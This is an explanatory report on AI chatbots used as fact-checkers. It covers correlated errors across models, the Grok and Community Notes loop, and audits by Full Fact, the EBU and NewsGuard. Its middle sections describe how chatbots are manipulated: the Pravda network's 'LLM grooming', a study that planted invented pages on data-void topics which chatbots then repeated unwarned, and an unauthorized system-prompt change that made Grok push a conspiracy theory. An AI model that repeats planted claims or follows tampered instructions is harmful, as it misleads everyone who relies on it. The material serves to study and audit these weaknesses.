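Grok's replies on X are dated, but most don't include a source, and they don't routinely include a confidence level. Grok can give a better answer the next time someone asks, but the old reply stays in its thread. X could have Grok post a correction under its earlier replies when its verdict changes on a post that many people have asked about.

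Community Notes usually cite sources, but only new ratings change a note's status, and X normally locks that status after two weeks. If the evidence changes after that, as it often does with scientific claims, the scoring system has no routine process for updating the status.

The WHO group's report on the virus is a better model than any of these, although it took more than three years to write. The group favours one explanation, describes the evidence, and specifies the missing data that could change its conclusion. An AI verifier could present much the same information in three sentences and search for the missing data every day.

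### Hedging on settled questions

Too much caution can also mislead people. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), experts say false balance, the equal treatment of unequally supported views, has encouraged conspiracy theories about the virus. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who contributed to the research on the Wuhan market, told Michigan Public (2023) that many news outlets had wrongly presented the Department of Energy's low-confidence assessment as proof that the two origins were equally plausible.

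Rasmussen has a stake in the dispute, but her objection is sound. A low-confidence judgement by one agency shouldn't cancel out a body of published research. An unsure verdict can also backfire, as the experiment with GPT-3.5 showed.

*The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* summarises a commentary by Gregory Asmolov, who proposes that AI systems show competing interpretations and the assumptions behind them instead of ruling on the truth. This would work well for the Eastmere argument about how much a council should spend on libraries. But if AI systems did this for every claim, they would present a baseless rumour as a respectable interpretation alongside the evidence against it.

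After the Valencia floods of 2024, a story spread that officials were hiding deaths in a car park. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es gave readers critical questions about what would have to be true for the story to hold, a technique it calls "argument-check". Readers can then see that a claim is weak even when nobody can produce a document that disproves it.

Facebook's February 2021 list of banned claims shows why different claims need different levels of caution. The list included the claims that COVID-19 was man-made, that vaccines cause autism, and that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine. Facebook treated them all as equally settled, but later reversed its ban on the first. A verifier that responded to the reversal by adding "experts disagree" to every item would have made the opposite mistake, and could have misled parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child.

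## Why different AI checkers make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts a chatbot's verdict can ask another chatbot the same question, but the second answer is a weaker check if both chatbots tend to be wrong about the same claims. In Full Fact's test, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all said a fake picture of a Ryanair window was real, so a user who consulted all three would have become more confident that it was real.

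### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two verifiers each get a share *p* of claims wrong, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, a mistake by one doesn't change the odds that the other is wrong too. If ρ is 1, they are always wrong together. The chance that both are wrong about a claim is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table shows the results when *p* is 10% and every verdict is either true or false.

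| Correlation (ρ) | Each verifier's error rate | Both are wrong | They disagree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 3.7% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Correlation matters to people who compare verifiers and treat disagreement as a warning. Because the error rate is the same in every row, it makes no difference to someone who uses only one verifier. With independent errors, a second verifier would contradict 90% of the first one's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.6, it would contradict only 36%.

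Adding more verifiers helps less than one might expect. Statisticians estimate how many independent verifiers a group of *n* is worth with this formula:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

When their votes are averaged, five verifiers with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.7. These figures don't directly give the chance that all five are wrong.

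A single shared source can produce a correlation this high. Suppose two verifiers rely on a website that is wrong about one claim in 16, and both repeat its errors. On all other claims, each errs independently 4% of the time. Each verifier is then wrong on 10% of claims, and both are wrong together on 6.4%, as in the 0.6 row of the table.

If better models eliminate the independent mistakes, each verifier's error rate falls to 6.25%. But the correlation between their errors rises to 1, so the two never disagree and users get no warning of the errors that remain.

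### How similar the errors of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random guessing would produce a match a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

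Some of this excess probably arises because certain wrong options are plausible enough to mislead people too, but that would hardly explain the most extreme cases. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did models that were more accurate, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

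similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right on 90% of true-or-false questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above the independent rate, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

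The website example suggests one possible reason for this trend. Better training may remove the mistakes peculiar to one model sooner than those that come from shared sources. If so, the models' remaining mistakes are becoming more alike partly because the models are improving, though this still makes it less useful to check a claim with a second model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to fact-checking. Nine models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, had to decide whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither, which is much the same judgement AI checkers make when they compare a claim with evidence. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the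 best single model at 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their agreement was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than agreement among independent models, which would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included many items on which the annotators had disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The annotators weren't fully independent either, but their effective number, 5.8, was much higher than the models'.

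Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

Using a different brand of AI checker may not do much to avoid shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 freely downloadable models judge the same true and false claims. On average, two models both accepted about 13% of the false claims. They also trained simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another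 type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

When two verifiers have different error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both are wrong becomes:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two verifiers are each wrong on 10% of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both would be wrong on 4.2% of claims. Replacing the second with one whose errors have a correlation of only 0.26 with the first's, but which is wrong on 15% of claims, would raise that figure to 4.3%. The lower correlation doesn't reduce shared mistakes here because the replacement is less accurate.

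The highest estimate comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The sizes of their errors were correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67. Models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than models from different families.

These results make 0.6 a rather pessimistic assumption for true-or-false verdicts, and a value between 0.2 and 0.4 more typical. However, most of the tests used fixed questions, while public chatbots search the live web to check new claims. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts in Renault and colleagues' sample, so their errors can't overlap completely. To get a good estimate for live fact-checking, researchers would have to give the same new claims to several chatbots and establish the correct answers independently.

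### What monoculture theory predicts

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop variety grown over a wide area, so one disease can destroy every field. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a single vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either evaluator's, but both firms would receive the same list. The firms hire in random order, and the second can't hire the person the first chose.

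If both firms use the algorithm, the second to choose gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get an independent judgment of the remaining candidates, which can help it more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions that common ranking models satisfy, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it.

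This result doesn't apply directly to fact-checking, because a verdict isn't used up when someone relies on it. A million people can use the best verifier without leaving anyone with the second-best answer. If that verifier is more accurate than their previous methods, their average accuracy will rise.

Two other assumptions are only partly true. People who ask Grok about the same post usually get the same verdict, but not always, and different chatbots disagree more often. Journalists aren't fully independent of each other either, because they read each other's work and often rely on the same news agencies.

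Each person gains by choosing the most accurate verifier, but when everyone chooses the same one, the public loses independent checks that might have exposed its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people use their own methods and are each right 80% of the time. On a typical claim, about 200 will be wrong, and the other 800 can argue with them. If everyone switches to a verifier that is right 90% of the time, the average number of people misled falls to 100. But they are now all wrong about the same claims, so one claim in ten misleads all 1,000 people and none of them can correct the others.

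Later work on hiring is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the losses in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Individuals can still fare badly, however. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random, though many of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job. For fact-checking, the worrying equivalent is a true claim that every verifier rejects.

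### Where the shared errors come from

Different products may use the same underlying model, which is the most direct cause of shared mistakes. In the larger dataset analysed by Kim and colleagues, pairs of models with the same base architecture agreed on their errors 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs. Users may not know about such links. For example, Truth Social's AI search tool runs on Perplexity's technology, according to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

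But two AI checkers that use the same technology can still reach different verdicts if they draw on different sources. DiResta spent a few hours with the Truth Social tool and found that it repeatedly cited the same few outlets, including Fox and The Epoch Times, and almost no mainstream media.

Separate models can also learn the same mistakes from similar text. This is hard to prove because many companies don't publish their training data. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists three possible causes of the correlated errors: shared knowledge from similar text, the way the questions were constructed, and mistakes in the answer key. An audit flagged possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers, and removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. The answer key was therefore not the main cause, but the other two explanations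 remain possible.

Human feedback might be another cause. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters at different companies reward the same confident style or the same judgements, the chatbots will become more alike. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found less variety in the answers of models trained this way. But that study compared answers from a single model, so it only indirectly supports the idea that feedback makes rival models similar.

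For fact-checking, shared evidence may matter more than any of these. Usmanova and colleagues found that poor search results can sharply reduce the accuracy of even a strong model. If two chatbots use the same search index, or different indexes that rank the same page first, the same poor result could mislead both. It is unclear how much the main chatbots' search indexes overlap, but the chatbots do cite some of the same sources. In the Stanford test, for example, chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

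In the Eastmere example, two chatbots from rival companies could both find the January article and wrongly report a 25% cut, even if their training were entirely different. A third chatbot would add far more by reading the minutes of the March meeting than by reading the January article more carefully.

### The loop between Grok and Community Notes

On X, Grok and Community Notes are connected in several ways, though they look like separate checks. When a user asks Grok whether a post is true, X treats the question as a sign that the post may need a note. One such signal can be enough to place a post in the largest feed available to AI note writers, according to Miller and colleagues. The Community Writer, which wrote 52% of the notes on display in June 2026, then uses Grok models to draft and screen a note. If raters approve the note, Grok can cite it the next time someone asks.

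| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Questions to Grok help choose posts for notes | Documented by Miller and colleagues |
| Grok models write and screen notes | Documented by Miller and colleagues and in X's published code |
| Grok cites notes in its replies | Documented by DFRLab in June 2025, for a note written by people |
| Grok cites notes that a Grok model wrote | Inferred from the links above |
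| The Community Writer uses Grok's earlier replies as evidence | Possible, because it can search public posts on X |
| Raters ask Grok before they rate a note | Possible, but no direct evidence |

The Community Writer also learns partly from its own output. One of its screening tools compares each draft with notes the Community Writer recently submitted, up to 100 that raters found helpful and 100 that failed. The model that selects posts learns from posts that previously received a helpful note, whoever wrote it. As AI writes more of the notes, more of this training data will reflect choices the system has already made.

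Suppose a user asks Grok about the Eastmere post, and Grok finds the January article and calls the post false. The question helps bring the post to the Community Writer, which finds the same article and drafts a note. Raters approve the note, and when the next user asks, Grok cites both the note and the article. The three apparent pieces of evidence all come from one outdated article.

The same connections can also spread corrections, as when Grok cited the Community Note about the fake airport video. Human raters are the main safeguard against the loop repeating errors, and they are most useful when they consult sources that Grok hasn't already found.

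The loop probably affects a small share of posts for now, because few of the posts people asked Grok about in early 2026 had a visible note. That share may have grown as AI has written more notes.

### The case for convergence

Some writers think it would be good if chatbots pushed people towards the same answers. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews calls media such as the printing press and social media "diverging" because they expose people to more conflicting accounts of reality. He calls media such as American network television "converging". In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts. He thinks language models are also converging because they learn from similar text and, unless users supply a lot of context, give everyone much the same answers.

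Matthews's main example is an argument on X over whether Renee Good had tried to run over Jonathan Ross, the immigration agent who shot and killed her in Minneapolis. Grok told users she hadn't, even though Elon Musk's company built it and many conservatives in the thread wanted a different answer. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar responses.

The philosopher Dan Williams makes a broader argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). He calls language models a "technocratising force" because they shift influence back towards experts, according to Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026). He argues that AI companies want to sell expert-level help to everyone, and that false or highly partisan answers would damage that business and expose them to legal risk. Chatbots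 can also respond patiently to one person's particular doubts, which no broadcaster can do.

Both writers qualify this view. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of chatbots. He also warns that experts are sometimes wrong and that losing diversity of opinion could be dangerous. Matthews worries that chatbots may flatter some users so much that they support delusions.

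The arithmetic partly supports the case for convergence. Two neighbours who consult independent verifiers with 10% error rates will get opposite verdicts on 18% of claims. If they consult the same verifier with that error rate, they will always get the same verdict, and on average neither will be misinformed more often. Fewer contradictory verdicts mean fewer arguments about basic facts but also fewer warnings of error, so a society can't have all the benefits of both shared and independent verifiers.

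The choice also depends on what people would use instead. If they would otherwise believe viral posts that are wrong far more than 10% of the time, a shared chatbot would leave most of them better informed. If they would otherwise consult several careful newspapers, the gain would be smaller and the loss of independent checks would matter more.

Network television shows the harm convergence can do when the shared view is wrong. The networks relied heavily on official sources, and Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) argues that this "helped the government wage a barbaric war in the name of lies". In 1961, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against racial segregation. According to the article, Smith could have said the same things without trouble a few years later. A medium whose outlets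 converge on one view therefore needs people outside it who can find new evidence and get it noticed.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two chatbots is good evidence when they relied on independent sources. If one used the council's minutes and the other its published accounts, both documents would have to be wrong for the verdict to be wrong. The second chatbot's agreement would add little evidence if both relied on the January article, or on two newspapers that had copied it.

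*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 language models with leading economists on 885 propositions. The models mostly matched the economists' consensus where there was one, but did systematically worse on propositions that divided the economists. Agreement among chatbots is therefore better evidence that a consensus exists than of which side is right in a live dispute.

It also helps to ask which shared bias could explain the agreement. When Grok contradicts its owner's politics and agrees with Claude and Gemini, the owner's influence probably isn't the reason. Similar training text or the same news reports could still explain it, so a user should compare the sources as well as the verdicts.

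Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Researchers ask two models about a claim and its exact opposite, such as "Eastmere cut its library budget by more than 30%" and "Eastmere cut its library budget by 30% or less". One claim must be false, so if both models accept both claims, both have made the same error.

This test would miss the Eastmere mistake. Two chatbots that had read the January article would both reject the first claim and accept the second. Their answers would be consistent but wrong, and only someone who found the March minutes could tell.

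## Planted sources and control by owners and states

Two chatbots that read the same outdated article make the same mistake by accident, but someone could also cause such a mistake on purpose. The more people rely on one verifier, the more an attacker gains by manipulating it. A propagandist has to get past 50 newsrooms to mislead the readers of 50 newspapers, but changing Grok's search results or its instructions may be enough to mislead everyone who asks it about a topic.

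Outsiders can try to mislead an AI fact-checker by publishing false pages where it will find them, while its owner can change its instructions directly. A government can run its own fact-checker or shape the text used to train others.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. It estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a March 2025 NewsGuard audit reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the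 network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

A planted article can reach users through a chatbot's live search or through the text used to train the chatbot's model. Planting articles to get them into training data is known as *LLM grooming*. Grooming would be the more serious problem, because the falsehood would stay in the model even after the article disappeared.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of grooming. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, repeating each question in Manchester and Bern to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, four used the site to support a falsehood, about 20 warned readers about the claim or its source, and about ten treated the site as one side of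 "conflicting reports".

The chatbots behind these averages differed widely. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so it must have cited the network in roughly three out of ten of its answers.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting as failures some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own test used only 13 questions, all asked in English on one day. Neither study's figure is a good estimate of what ordinary users see, but the lower one is probably closer, since few people ask about the details of obscure Pravda stories.

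Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about topics that reputable outlets hadn't covered. Researchers call such a gap a *data void*. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else, not because Russia had manipulated them. That is a good argument against grooming as the explanation, but planting remains a concern because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, and someone can also create a gap by inventing a topic.

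### When the planted page is the only one

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 topics with few or no reliable sources and published one page of invented claims about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, usually as a cited source. Pages on the most obscure sites never appeared, so publishing a page online isn't enough to get it into the answers.

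Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a planted page included a warning about it. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, repeated invented material without a warning. Sceptical questions made a warning more likely, but even then ChatGPT gave one in only 54% of cases and Gemini in 29%. Neither the tone of the question nor the choice of chatbot had a clear effect on whether the planted page appeared.

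Claims attached to breaking news were the most likely to get through. The fake site about the Bondi Beach hero also exploited breaking news.

These rates apply only to people who ask about the planted topic, and Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already prompted them to ask. A parent who heard about an invented supplement on an online forum might search for it by name, but one who asks which supplements are safe would probably never see the planted page.

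### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Most state propaganda concerns events that other people are also writing about, and chatbots handle it much better. In the test NPR published with NewsGuard in August 2026, six chatbots debunked such falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

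They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in mid-July and got 180 answers. An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots rejected the premise of the monastery question.

NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and compared only their worst failures with the chatbots'. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the falsehood, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine could pass with a single sound link, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

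The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked the claims more than half the time overall, but less often than the chatbots did, and they left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing showed one for fewer than half. People see these summaries without choosing to consult an AI.

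The standard for the worst failures was also lenient toward chatbots. Meta AI treated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a real article from the magazine *Le Point*. Its answer avoided the worst category because it mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. The questions are unusual, but testing resistance to propaganda requires asking about it. The test covered only 15 narratives, all in English, so the results could differ for other claims or languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer.

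The chatbots probably did better here than in the test by Guerra and colleagues because NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every narrative, while the invented topics had none. As with breaking news, part of the defence is to keep publishing reliable pages.

### When Grok's instructions changed

A chatbot's owner can change its answers without planting any sources. Every chatbot receives a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the company writes and the model processes before each question. Changing one sentence in it can change the answers for all users at once.

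At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, then the company behind Grok, changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, the bot responded to unrelated posts by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One of those posts asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

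xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, monitor the bot constantly, and stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. Elon Musk, who owned the company, had himself claimed that South African leaders were pushing for genocide of white people, as AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* noted, but that doesn't show he ordered the change. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP she was especially concerned about Grok receiving "instructions to provide pre-authorized answers".

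Grok failed again in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that a code update had activated for about 16 hours. The failure looks more like carelessness than an attempt to steer verdicts, but it happened after the company had promised tighter controls.

People noticed both episodes quickly because the replies were so strange. An instruction to distrust three newspapers on one subject would be much harder to spot, because Grok would still answer the question it was asked, with links and plausible reasons. However, Grok has often contradicted Musk's political allies, as it did over the shooting of Renee Good, so the owner's views don't determine every answer.

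### What published prompts and code reveal

A published system prompt lets outsiders read a company's standing instructions and compare versions. If xAI added a line telling Grok to trust official statements over newspapers, a journalist could find it and ask why. The Community Writer's published code also shows the order of its checks and which accounts X's team has used.

But the published prompt may differ from the one in use. An employee who secretly changes the live prompt is unlikely to update the public copy, so publication alone would not have exposed the May 2025 change. Outsiders would also need some way to confirm that the two versions match.

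Neither a prompt nor the code around a model shows what the model learned in training. The Community Writer's code can show that it uses CN Grok to draft notes, but not which kinds of note CN Grok has learned to prefer. A company could also change which websites its search tool favours without touching the prompt. Outsiders can detect some hidden changes by asking a chatbot the same questions every day and looking for sudden differences in its answers, though they would have to guess which subjects to ask about. Some companies may have legal duties to disclose more, which the next section covers.

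### Governments that run fact-checkers

Asmolov (2026) argues in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* that authoritarian governments have adopted fact-checking because it gives them a respectable way to reject criticism. When a government can't block an unwelcome story, it can label the story fake instead. Asmolov expects AI to strengthen this tactic, since people often treat a machine's answer as neutral and can't see who shaped it.

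Russia's state-backed project War on Fakes uses the language of fact-checking to endorse claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismiss others. In April 2025, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman announced the Global Fact-Checking Network, whose founders include the state news agency TASS. Its name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, which Euronews considers unlikely to be a coincidence. In Iran, fact-checkers linked to the government correctly reported that protest photographs had been altered with AI, but falsely presented this as proof that the protests were staged.

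It is less clear how much AI these projects use. The head of TASS has said that the Russian network uses AI to identify false information, but Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent rather than evidence of a working system. The evidence about national chatbots is better. Journalists at Meduza found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused to discuss the war in Ukraine, while the Chinese model DeepSeek avoids sensitive topics in Chinese politics.

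State-run AI verifiers also exist in less repressive countries. In January 2025 Malaysia's communications ministry launched Aifa, a fact-checking chatbot on WhatsApp (Malay Mail, 2025). It compares a message with sources the government considers reliable, according to The Star's *Chatbot to combat fake news* (2025). This could be very useful for checking a rumour about a flood or a fake message from a bank, but it is a poor way to check a claim that the ministry itself has lied, whatever the people who run it intend.

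Asmolov worries that national AI systems will give each country its own version of the facts. Many national verifiers would at least avoid a single worldwide point of failure. The danger is greater in a country that removes the alternatives, and Asmolov reports that Russia has begun drafting a law to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

### State media inside other companies' chatbots

A government can also influence verifiers it doesn't run. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese web text that developers use to train language models. About 1.6% of the documents closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

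In an experiment, after a small open model was trained further on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models' answers about governments were more favourable in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

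The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, and a favourable tone isn't the same as a false verdict. Waight and colleagues also think the influence has been unintentional so far. But their findings suggest that the NPR test, which used only English, may make chatbots look more resistant than they are for many users.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) found that live search cited state-controlled media more often when people asked in a country's own language. State-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets, compared with 6.0% when people asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference, and there is too little data to say much about other countries.

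Developers can filter out some of this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network's sites from the training data and filtered Russian-language text by topic. But blocking known sites would miss much of the Chinese material, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a recognised government or news site and the rest had spread to other pages.

### How the routes compare

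| Route | Who can act | How visible the change is | How quickly someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page that a search finds | Anyone who can get a page into search results | Users can see the page if the answer links to it, but often get no warning | Quickly, once the company blocks the site or a better source appears |
| Altered system prompt | A few people at the company | Obvious if the answers are strange, otherwise hard to see | Within hours, once the company decides to |
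| Altered training | The company | Very hard to see from outside | Slowly, because it needs more training or a new model |
| State-run verifier | The government | Users may know who runs it, but not how it chooses sources | Only when the government agrees |
| State media in training data | A government that controls much of the text in a language | Visible mainly in comparisons between languages | Slowly, because removing the influence can damage the model |

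A small distortion in a chatbot's answers can mislead as many people as a large one if it lasts longer. Suppose an altered prompt corrupts Grok's answers to all the stock-phrase questions it receives, at 8,000 a day, and the company fixes the prompt after six hours. About 2,000 people would get a bad answer. Suppose instead that 25 people a day ask a chatbot about an invented supplement, and 22% of them receive the planted claims without a warning. Over a year, this would also mislead about 2,000 people, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing.

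## Who audits AI fact-checkers

When a company misses an error in its own chatbot or keeps quiet about one, the public depends on outsiders to find it. By late 2026, charities, broadcasters, companies and universities were testing chatbots and publishing the results. None of them can make a company respond. When Full Fact asked for comment on the errors it reported in August, OpenAI and Google objected to its methods and X didn't reply.

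### The main auditors

Full Fact now also tests chatbots more regularly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on political questions. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

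Full Fact gets some of its money from companies whose products it might test. Meta and Google provided about a quarter of its £3.05 million income in 2025, according to Full Fact's *Funding*. The charity says its funders have no input into its editorial decisions, and it has published many errors made by Google's Gemini. Still, an auditor that can't afford to lose a company's money is in a weak position to criticise that company.

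The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test chatbots in 14 languages. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The broadcasters had 271 journalists rate 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

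The 45% figure covers all significant problems, not just false answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), such as a link that didn't support the claim, while 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Journalists found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

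The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they compete with chatbots for audiences. They also told the chatbots to use the broadcasters' articles where possible, which few ordinary users would do. But they chose the questions well in advance, so the test included fewer fast-moving stories, on which chatbots do worse.

The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, when it called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The chatbots have changed a great deal since the journalists tested them in May and June 2025. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

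NewsGuard's monitor is more frequent but usually reports only an average for all the chatbots. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* argues that naming the worst performer would distract from a problem across the industry. But an average doesn't help anyone choose a chatbot, and it puts little pressure on the company behind the worst one. NewsGuard (2025) named the chatbots for the first time after a year of audits. It explained that it had kept them anonymous to encourage companies to cooperate, but that the stakes had "grown too high".

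*Introducing NewsBench*, from the company Forum AI, covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. About 30% contained at least one factual error, with rates ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Among answers about elections, 90% were flawed, but this figure combines errors, political bias and poor sources, so an accurate, balanced answer counts as flawed if it cites a foreign state-controlled news site. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

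AI judges scored these answers, which Forum AI calls "expert-judged". The company adjusted the judges until they agreed with the expert consensus 86% of the time. They disagreed the other 14% of the time, which is more than ChatGPT's error rate, so slightly stricter or more lenient judges could change ChatGPT's rate considerably.

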